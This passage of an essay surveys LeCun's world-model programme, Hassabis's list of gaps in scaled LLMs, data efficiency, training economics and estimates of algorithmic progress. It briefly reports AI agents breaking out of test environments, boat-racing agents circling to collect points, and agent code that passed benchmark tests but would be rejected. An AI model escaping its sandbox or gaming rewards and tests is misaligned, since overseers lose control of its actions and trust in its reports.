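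The second condition made a large difference in an experiment with a simulated two-joint robot arm. When the training images showed the arm in evenly spread positions, the representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. It never accounted for more than 50% when the images came from a goal-directed program, which kept the arm in a narrow range of positions. Similarly, the Othello networks learned more about the rules from random games than from good ones.

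This complicates real applications, because most recorded behaviour has a purpose. Drivers usually stay in their lane, for example, so a collection of driving videos contains few skids. Tech Times also reports that LeCun's group tested current world models in a second paper and found them brittle.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) later questioned part of the theory in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They found that the penalty fails to produce the round cloud in practice and conflicts with the rest of the training objective. This suggests that the May proof describes an ideal that trained networks don't reach. They relaxed the rule, controlling the length and direction of the representations without requiring the two to be independent. On the main ImageNet collection, their version matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, a large gain in compute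 efficiency from a small design change.

### AMI Labs and LeCun's position in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after twelve years, to build world models at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. According to Observer, he said the project had begun inside Meta with Mark Zuckerberg's support, but that Meta's priorities had shifted towards catching up with its competitors. In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it "starts with fundamental research" and wouldn't release a product within months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

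AMI has said little about its progress since. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who helped lead the V-JEPA 2 project and now runs AMI's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). V-JEPA 2 and the LeJEPA papers therefore remain the main public evidence for LeCun's programme, and neither comes close to the breadth of a leading LLM.

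LeCun has been inconsistent about how limited LLMs are. In March he told Wired that they were becoming very good at writing code but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In June he said that building better language models could be one path, but called it "kind of a slow way", Observer reported. By September he was again telling an audience in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

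LeCun's June remark is a much weaker claim than his others. If LLMs are merely slow, his case is about efficiency, and developers with enough money could still reach general intelligence by scaling them. If LLMs are a dead end, there must be some ability that no amount of scaling will produce. The evidence on robots and video supports the weaker claim. To support the stronger one, LeCun would need to identify such an ability, and his most precise attempt, the argument from compounding errors, has not held up.

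He also rejects the term AGI. He told Manyika that human intelligence "is not general at all", because evolution shaped it for survival and a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. He said people use AGI to mean human-level AI, and he prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" for advanced systems. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. The dispute is mostly about words, since most definitions of AGI would include a system with the full range of human abilities, whether or not those abilities are general.

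LeCun doesn't expect his approach to succeed quickly. He has said that world models may take about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025). In his Brown University lecture, he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

LeCun's low opinion of LLMs also shapes his view of their dangers. In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed badly designed environments and said the agents had done what people asked.

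In the same interview, LeCun described AMI's work as AI for the physical world and therefore not about language, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). This aim is narrower than replacing LLMs. A company could achieve it by building robots that reliably handle unfamiliar objects, while LLMs kept improving at mathematics, programming and office work.

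## Hassabis on what scaling still lacks

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, is sure that large pretrained models will be part of AGI. In mid-2026 he thought there was about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. He finds current models lacking in continual learning, selective memory, long-term planning, consistency and creativity. Partial remedies exist for all five, but most use more computation, so they could bring models closer to AGI-like behaviour without making them efficient. Some other researchers think the missing idea is a better way of learning, which would narrow the efficiency gap with the brain.

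### How his position changed

At a conference in December 2025, Hassabis said that developers must push the scaling of current systems "to the maximum", according to The Hans India's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI*. He said scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety of the AGI system". The same month, after LeCun had called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS", Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

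In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that existing methods might be enough but that, if pressed, he would bet on needing one or two more big innovations. He added that scaling, as he uses the word, "also involves innovation", so his position has changed less than it seems. He could therefore count a new training method as scaling when someone else would call it a missing idea.

By April, Hassabis was saying that scaling still brought results, "although they're a bit less than they were at the start", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The Chinchilla law predicts smaller returns as models grow, so they are not a sign that scaling is about to stop working. With an exponent of 0.35, making a model ten times larger removes 55% of the loss caused by its limited size, and another tenfold increase removes only a further 25% of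 the original amount.

Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that in May Hassabis was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. Soon afterwards, he gave the 50% estimate in a podcast quoted by Transformer, saying that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation". This was a small move towards scaling from January, when he had leaned towards the view that ideas were still missing.

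On 5 August, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The company abolished the lab's separate title of chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, now reports directly to Pichai, according to Observer. Six weeks later, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its directors, Shane Legg, James Manyika and Hassabis, wrote that AI still fails at some elementary tasks and lacks the consistency and creativity of a full AGI, but they expected these gaps to close soon.

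In October Hassabis said he now expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

| When he spoke | Forecast for AGI | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 | Business Standard |
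| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | About 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 | Axios |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Mint |

The midpoint of Hassabis's forecast range moved about four years earlier over nine months. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), the critic Gary Marcus compared the January and May forecasts and sided with the January one, because Hassabis had said then that current systems were nowhere near human creativity. Progress with agents explains part of the change, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis also told Axios that he had chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists prepare. His forecasts are informed opinion and don't show which of the missing abilities he thinks DeepMind is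 about to solve.

Hassabis has said less about efficiency than about ability. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that he listed learning from a few examples among the gaps in current AI. In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), he also told a Stanford audience about watching IBM's Deep Blue play Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s. Kasparov's brain impressed him more than the machine, because it could compete with a brute-force supercomputer and also speak five languages and drive a car. He concluded that Deep Blue lacked something. But Deep Blue won the 1997 match, so the story also shows that an inefficient machine can beat a person in at least one narrow task.

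### Continual learning

In February, Hassabis said that released models are "kind of frozen", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quoted him as wanting systems that "continually learn online from experience". Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which adapts its assistant to a user's own data. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that this feature was only a first step, because he wants learning that changes the model itself, not just the contents of its context window.

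Continually updating one shared model takes relatively little computation. If a developer trained the K2 flagship every day on a billion new tokens mixed with a billion old ones, a year of training would take about 10²³ operations, or 4% of what its pretraining took. This estimate assumes six operations per active parameter per token.

A harder problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new can damage what it already knows. A model with only two weights can show this. It multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. It has learned weights of 1 and 1, so it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. A new task requires the answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second weight doesn't affect this answer, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The model now gets the new task right, but it answers 4 instead of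 2 when both inputs are 1.

Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, so the model forgot the old task even though it could have learned both. Mixing old examples with the new ones, a method called replay, would lead training to those weights. An LLM has billions of weights, and most of them contribute to many skills, so a developer can't easily tell which old examples the model will get wrong after new training.

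Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter most to earlier skills. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, including Hassabis, proposed this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). In simplified form, their training procedure minimises:

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, w_i* is the value of each weight after the old task, F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ controls the strength of the protection. In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally to the old task. With F = 1, λ = 2 and squared error on the new task, training stops at weights of 2 and 1, and both answers are wrong by 1. The formula penalises each weight separately, so training misses the solution in which the two change together. In DeepMind's experiments, the method helped one network keep its skill at earlier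 Atari games while it learned new ones, although separate networks, each trained on a single game, scored higher.

The brain appears to use a kind of replay. In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that people have two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a new experience quickly, then reactivates the memory during rest and sleep so that the cortex can absorb it slowly alongside older knowledge. Recordings from rats support the idea, since cells that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps. In 2016 Dharshan Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland suggested that the hippocampus may favour surprising or rewarding memories during replay.

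An LLM has rough equivalents of both stores. Its context window takes in new information immediately, and its weights hold what it learned slowly in training. But a released model has no regular process for moving what it learns from its context window into its weights.

Developers also have practical reasons for freezing the weights. They test a particular version before release, and later learning could undo its safety training. If one shared model learned from everyone's conversations, it might reveal one user's private information in its answers to another. Giving each user a separate copy would avoid that, but a billion copies of the K2 flagship would take up 750 exabytes. The operator also could no longer save energy by processing many users' requests with the same weights.

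Smaller personal additions to the model are more practical. A layer with a 10,000-by-10,000 table of weights has 100 million weights. A developer can leave that table unchanged and add the product of two thin tables, one 10,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 10,000. This adapter makes personal learning much less demanding because it has only 160,000 numbers to train and store, but an adapter that keeps learning can still lose what it learned earlier.

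Hassabis pointed out to Kantrowitz that DeepMind's AlphaZero had already kept improving through its own play. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero could practise without harming anyone. By December 2026 LLMs could improve with practice by keeping notes, as Epoch AI's board game showed. Developers still released them with frozen weights, however, so practice did not produce the lasting change in the model that Hassabis wants.

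### Choosing what to remember

Longer context windows let a model remember more without changing its weights. Hassabis prefers a more selective memory. He told Kantrowitz that the brain saves effort this way: "don't store everything, just store the important things".

Storing everything is expensive. For each token in its context, an LLM keeps two lists of numbers in every layer, which attention uses to find and retrieve earlier information. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each with eight pairs of lists of 128 numbers, at two bytes a number:

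2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes per token

At that rate, a million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than four H100 chips can hold. The 200 million tokens a person takes in by adulthood would take 65 terabytes. Computation grows even faster than memory, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. A text ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

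Selective memory is difficult because a system has to choose what to keep before it is clear what it will need. For example, a notice period in a contract looks unimportant until the client wants to leave. The software that condenses an LLM's history has the same problem. Tom's Guide notes that assistants still lose track of important details in long conversations.

One approach is to keep whatever is surprising. In *Titans* (2024), Ali Behrouz and two colleagues at Google added a small memory network whose weights change as the model processes text. The memory predicts the information associated with each token, and the larger its error, the more its weights change. Older contents gradually fade to make room. The memory stays the same size however long the text is, so the computation required grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square.

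This is also a limited form of continual learning, because some weights change during use. But Behrouz and colleagues tested it on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and surprise is an imperfect guide to importance, since a random string of digits is very surprising but usually not worth remembering.

### Planning and DeepMind's generated worlds

Hassabis said in February that today's systems can plan over short periods but not coherently over long ones, according to Business Standard. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible plans. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans of 20 steps. A planner that can divide the task into four stages of five steps each has to consider only 400,000. People do this constantly, but it works only if the planner picks good intermediate goals, which is hard in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers were already publishing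 on this kind of hierarchical learning in the early 1990s, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that assumes a general solution within two or three years.

LLMs have improved at long tasks. According to Transformer, by mid-2026 they could complete many long and complicated jobs without supervision but were still often unreliable at work with many steps.

Planning also depends on imagining what would happen. McDowell describes how Hassabis showed in 2007, before he founded DeepMind, that patients with hippocampus damage had lost the ability to imagine rich new scenes as well as to recall the past. DeepMind's best-known attempt to give machines something similar is Genie 3, a world model it announced in August 2025.

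Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a person or a program can move around in. It generates 24 frames a second, predicting each one from the earlier frames and the latest action. It has no separate map or physics engine, so when someone turns away from a house and back, the model has to reconstruct the house's appearance from earlier frames. At a resolution of 1,280 by 720, it produces about 66 million colour values every second.

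LeCun's JEPA avoids that work by predicting abstract representations. LeCun wants a machine to use its world model internally to compare actions before choosing one, whereas DeepMind uses Genie 3 mainly to generate places where other programs can practise. For example, DeepMind has put SIMA 2, a game-playing agent built on its Gemini LLM, into worlds that Genie 3 generated. Dreamer 4 is closer to LeCun's aim because it learned Minecraft by practising inside its own predictions, but like Genie 3, it generates images.

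An advantage of DeepMind's approach is that people can see the flaws in a generated world, and there are often many. Transformer reports that programs can stay in a Genie 3 world for only a few minutes and can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, a rival company, wrote that such models generate "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city that looks perfect from above can be incoherent at street level.

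Longer and more accurate simulations would help robots, but they would help less with the planning that most professional work requires. Somebody planning a year of research needs to predict how colleagues will react and which experiments will fail, and a video of the laboratory would add little. LLMs may already be a better starting point for these predictions. This supports Hassabis's view that they will be a component of AGI, and it counts against any programme that relies on video alone.

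### Consistency

Hassabis calls current models "jagged intelligences" because they can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary mathematics wrong when someone words the question differently. A human expert doesn't usually fail at easy versions of problems in their own field. On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said the models still couldn't play a decent game of chess.

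A likely cause is that training covers some subjects and phrasings much better than others. A network learns general methods along with narrower patterns that happened to work on its training data, and an unusual wording can trigger the wrong pattern. This inconsistency is hard to see in average scores. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent.

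Developers can reduce random mistakes by generating several answers and taking the most common one. If each answer is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but it takes five times the computation. Voting doesn't correct the failures Hassabis describes, in which the model misreads a question the same way on every attempt.

The unevenness persisted in late 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did far better at hard mathematics than at professional work. Its scores don't measure elementary mistakes, which may have become rarer, but they are much less even than Hassabis expects of a general intelligence.

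### Creativity

Hassabis thinks posing the right question is harder than answering one. In January he told Kantrowitz that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve", referring to the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He wants a system that can come up with important conjectures of its own.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a far greater achievement than the results Hassabis was dismissing. It still doesn't meet his standard, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859 and Alpöge guided the approach. But that standard may be too strict a test of originality. Mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to settle an old question, so a hard enough proof can require some of the creativity that he credits only to asking new questions.

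Business Chief describes a more precise test that Hassabis has proposed. A developer would train a model only on knowledge available in about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would also test data efficiency. Far less text survives from before 1911 than leading models now use, though still much more than Einstein needed, and a model trained on it might fail because it never became competent at physics.

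Hassabis cites DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines an LLM with a form of artificial evolution, as a way to discover new knowledge. The LLM proposes changes to a program, another program scores each version, and the LLM then makes further changes to the best ones. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. It can find new solutions, but people had to choose a problem worth solving and write the scoring program.

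Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that LLMs alone will ever produce a truly new idea. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, which still has small holes no matter how much data and how many parameters go into it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, adds a structured set of concepts that can change after training. The company describes a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing as an early success. But when two Transformer journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task, it produced something similar, and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades. The example therefore doesn't show that adding the set of concepts makes the system more creative.

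### More computation as the remedy

A defender of scaling can accept Hassabis's whole list and reply that none of it requires a new principle. Replay preserves old skills, longer contexts hold more memories, search improves plans, voting makes answers more consistent, and an evolutionary process can find original solutions. Developers already know how to use these methods, and all of them work better with more computation. On this view, the way to get AGI-like behaviour is to combine them and scale them up.

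The reply is fairly strong for planning and consistency, where more computation per answer has already helped. It is weaker for continual learning, because replay works best when developers know which old skills to protect and can schedule the training. A system that learns from each day's work would have to do both itself. The reply is also weak for creativity, where people still write the scoring program.

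If the reply is right, though, the methods it relies on widen the efficiency gap. Mixing in an equal amount of old text doubles the computation needed to train on new text, and taking a vote among five answers requires five times the computation of producing one. Better planning can sometimes save computation, as when GPT-6 Astra used less on a set of games by reasoning longer before each move, but such savings are limited because they come from avoiding wasted steps.

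DeepMind's history shows that ideas can also make up for a shortage of data. AlphaFold, the program that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 150,000 known structures. Hassabis told McDowell's audience that this was very little data for machine learning. Most people in the field had expected to need another 10 or 20 years to gather enough. The team succeeded by designing the system around proteins, and DeepMind then used it to predict about 200 million structures. But that design also limits AlphaFold to this task, so it doesn't show how to make a general system learn from little data.

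Hassabis can pursue both approaches because DeepMind has the resources. In April he said he "would back us to make those breakthroughs" if any were missing, according to a Versolexis transcript.

### Researchers who want a better way to learn

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main weakness of LLMs is that they generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career and thinks today's models resemble the first. He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and, as quoted by Transformer, says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

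Sutskever notes that people learn even mathematics and programming from little data. Evolution might explain why they learn to see and walk so easily, but no ancestor needed mathematics or programming. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just better inherited knowledge. He would not describe his ideas for such a method, so outsiders can't test them. The leading models' results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest form of his criticism, as they do against that of LeCun's similar complaint.

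Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, places more importance on what evolution built in. An LLM's main training objective is very simple, but Marblestone thinks the brain may have many specialised rewards that switch on at different ages and direct a child's attention to what is worth learning. For example, newborns minutes old prefer to look at patterns arranged like a face. A baby with that preference collects a lot of data about people without anyone selecting it.

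The brain could also learn abstract ideas from crude innate signals. Suppose a simple circuit makes a child flinch at anything small and dark that scuttles. The cortex learns to predict the flinch from whatever comes before it, and eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to alarm the child. The genome only has to specify the circuit.

On this account, people may be no better than machines at learning in general. Marblestone told Transformer that people "might be better at learning the things that are relevant in the human world". A reward for looking at faces, for example, wouldn't help a program predict how a protein folds. Sutskever's point about mathematics is the obvious objection to this account. Curiosity and the wish to impress other people could be innate rewards that push a child towards any subject, but neuroscientists don't yet understand the brain's rewards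 in enough detail to settle this.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and left DeepMind in 2026, wants machines to learn from their own experience instead of human text. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing a human game and beat the strongest conventional program. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton argued that human data limits a system to what people already know. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a user's exam marks or resting heart rate.

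This approach would address creativity and continual learning, but AlphaZero's record gives little reason to expect it to be data-efficient. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000. Rewards are also much harder to define outside a game. Even in a video game, according to Transformer, agents that OpenAI trained to race boats drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to correct the reward, which would bring some human judgement back into a method meant to work without human data.

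Byrnes, who set the driving challenge, makes the boldest claim about efficiency. In his essay *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that researchers will discover a more brain-like method, and that a system with human-level ability could then run at human speed on roughly one gaming graphics card. In his view, LLMs are a different kind of technology, and making them larger would not lead to this method.

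Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card from 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a tenth of what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain, but within the range he found plausible. Memory is a bigger problem, because the card holds 32 gigabytes, while Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate of the capacity of the brain's synapses is 59 terabytes, about 1,800 times as much. Byrnes could be right only if most of that capacity is unnecessary for intelligence or if a program can store the same knowledge far more compactly.

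Even this system would use more energy than a brain. The card draws up to 575 watts, about 29 times the brain's 20 watts. If the program took 20 years to learn from experience, it would use about 100 megawatt-hours, a three-thousandth of the electricity used to train Grok 4. The brain proves that an efficient method exists, but it doesn't show how hard that method is to find or whether it would run well on a chip that has to fetch its weights from memory.

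## Whether the inefficiency matters, and whether AI can reduce it

A developer trains a model once and can then sell its work billions of times, so even a very inefficient learner can be worth building. The inefficiency matters more when few people need a skill, or when the work changes faster than the developer can retrain the model. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to about a sixth of what it was the year before, but there is much less evidence that the amount of data needed is falling. AI already speeds up research at one leading company. In the best test so far, it did so by tuning and combining known methods, but matching a child's data efficiency may require a new method.

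### Spreading the cost of a slow learner

Patel made the economic case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. That person would spend a lifetime studying and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can get through the same material in one training run, and the developer can then run as many copies as customers will pay for.

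A rough calculation shows how much waste this allows. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) calls developing a leading model a "multi-billion-dollar proposition". Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop, stays useful for a year, and does work worth $50 an hour more than the cost of running it. It would recover its development cost after 100 million hours of work, about what 50,000 full-time employees do in a year. A learner ten times as wasteful would cost $50 billion and have to do the work of 500,000 people, which is still far fewer than work in offices.

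The example assumes that the developer collects the whole $50. If competition lets customers keep nine-tenths of it, the threshold rises tenfold. Competitors also catch up quickly. Patel cites a finding by Epoch AI that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If the developer has four months to earn back its $5 billion, the model must do the work of 150,000 people during that time. Inefficient learning can be worthwhile for society under the shared-cost argument, but the company that pays for it may still lose money.

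### What a new skill costs

Training remains expensive after pretraining. Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write exemplary market research. For each skill, hundreds of experts may write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. This industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

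Models need the examples because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that a model already does occasionally. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, that falls to 0.1%, and the developer will probably pay for a thousand failures and learn nothing from them. Expert examples raise the chance per attempt enough to make trial and error practical. Even then, GRPO, a common training method, requires many attempts at each task because it works by comparing them with one another.

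Suppose 300 experts each spend 100 hours on one skill at $100 an hour, which costs $3 million. The model then makes 1,000 attempts at each of 5,000 tasks, using 20,000 tokens per attempt. At $10 per million tokens, that adds $1 million, bringing the total to $4 million. If a person could learn the skill in 200 paid hours at $50 an hour, or $10,000, teaching the model is cheaper once more than 400 people would otherwise need to learn it. Few employers need 400 people who understand one factory's unusual machinery, so training people remains cheaper for that kind of skill.

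### Work that keeps changing

The comparison also depends on how long the skill stays useful. If the rules change and each of those 400 people needs a day to learn the new ones, their employers pay $160,000 in wages. Repeating the model's whole training would cost 25 times as much, and the work might change again before the developer had finished. A developer can often avoid retraining by putting the new rules in the prompt, where models learn quickly. This works less well when the change is hard to write down, such as a shift in how customers behave or in what a particular manager wants, which an employee picks up through practice.

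Patel thinks some jobs involve far more unfamiliar work than others. He thinks software engineers face new kinds of problems every day, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

Benchmark scores can make models look readier for such work than they are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied AI agents' code that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. According to METR's *Notes* for March 2026, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of that code.

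OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have a similar weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that a program can grade, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train on.

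### How fast training is getting cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It uses estimates of training compute to separate the gains due to more computation from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

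By the central estimate, training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 800 times as many operations as a brain performs in 20 years. If the number of operations needed for the same performance fell sixfold each year, then within four years a developer could match Grok 4's benchmark scores using no more operations than the brain performs in those 20. New leading models may keep using far more.

Estimates of how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared the models that had used the least computation to reach each level of capability, and found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A commenter objected that the result depended on a few models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models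 could easily improve on these, the commenter argued, and leaving them out would probably give a figure close to earlier estimates of about threefold a year.

None of these figures measures data efficiency. A better design can save computation without reducing the amount of training text, as it did for the K2 models. A developer can also save computation by training a small model on text that a larger one has written. The small model then takes little computation to train, but only because someone has already trained the large one.

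### What the loss curves measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published the pretraining loss of their models, which they used to keep secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

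Most of the recent fall in loss came suddenly. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss almost three years later. He also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's curve also shows a large drop for an unreleased model from November.

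A lower loss doesn't show how much text or computation the model needed to reach it, and OpenAI did not publish those amounts alongside the curve. Loss also misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's older models:

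| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but o1 and o3 scored higher because they had learned to reason at length. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has increased capabilities more than extra computation has in recent years. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though that count covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments that made the run more efficient. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

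### Better algorithms or better data

Patel doubts that models have become much better learners in the last few years. He thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data. He cites how quickly rivals catch up, because a competitor can copy what a model has learned by collecting its answers but can't easily see how the developer trained it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because open-model developers such as DeepSeek have also designed efficient methods of their own.

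His view conflicts with Kaplan's less than it seems. In estimates like Ho's, "software" includes better data, because it covers every improvement that doesn't come from more computation. A developer who replaces careless web posts with clear textbooks will get a better model from the same amount of computation, and these estimates would count that as algorithmic progress even if the learning method stayed the same.

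Byrnes tries to separate the two in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He credits the Transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, with a very large efficiency gain in 2017 and 2018. He thinks improvements to the core learning method since then have probably raised training efficiency by a factor of less than ten, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts designs account for a factor of two or three, and five other well-known changes for a combined factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes says he wrote the analysis quickly and has never trained an LLM, so the figures are rough.

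He also explains how an estimate can show progress when the method hasn't improved. Suppose the Transformer is twice as efficient as the older design in small models and 20 times as efficient in large ones. A developer who switches to it while building small models and then scales up will appear to make a further tenfold gain without changing the method again.

His test case is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests one way to divide up the saving:

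6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the learning method and the data reduce the number of operations. By these guesses, they reduced it 40-fold in seven years, about 1.7-fold a year, far less than sixfold. Small models may understate the trend, because some improvements help more at larger sizes. The guesses still support Patel's view, since data contributed more than the learning method. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learns from educational pages that its makers selected much more carefully.

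Progress can be faster when many people work on one narrow problem. In a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*. Part of that 31-fold speedup came from fitting the program to the chips, which can only go so far. But developers later used Muon, one entrant's new procedure for adjusting the weights, to train large models such as Kimi K2. AI agents set four of the contest's 77 records.

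### How well models choose experiments

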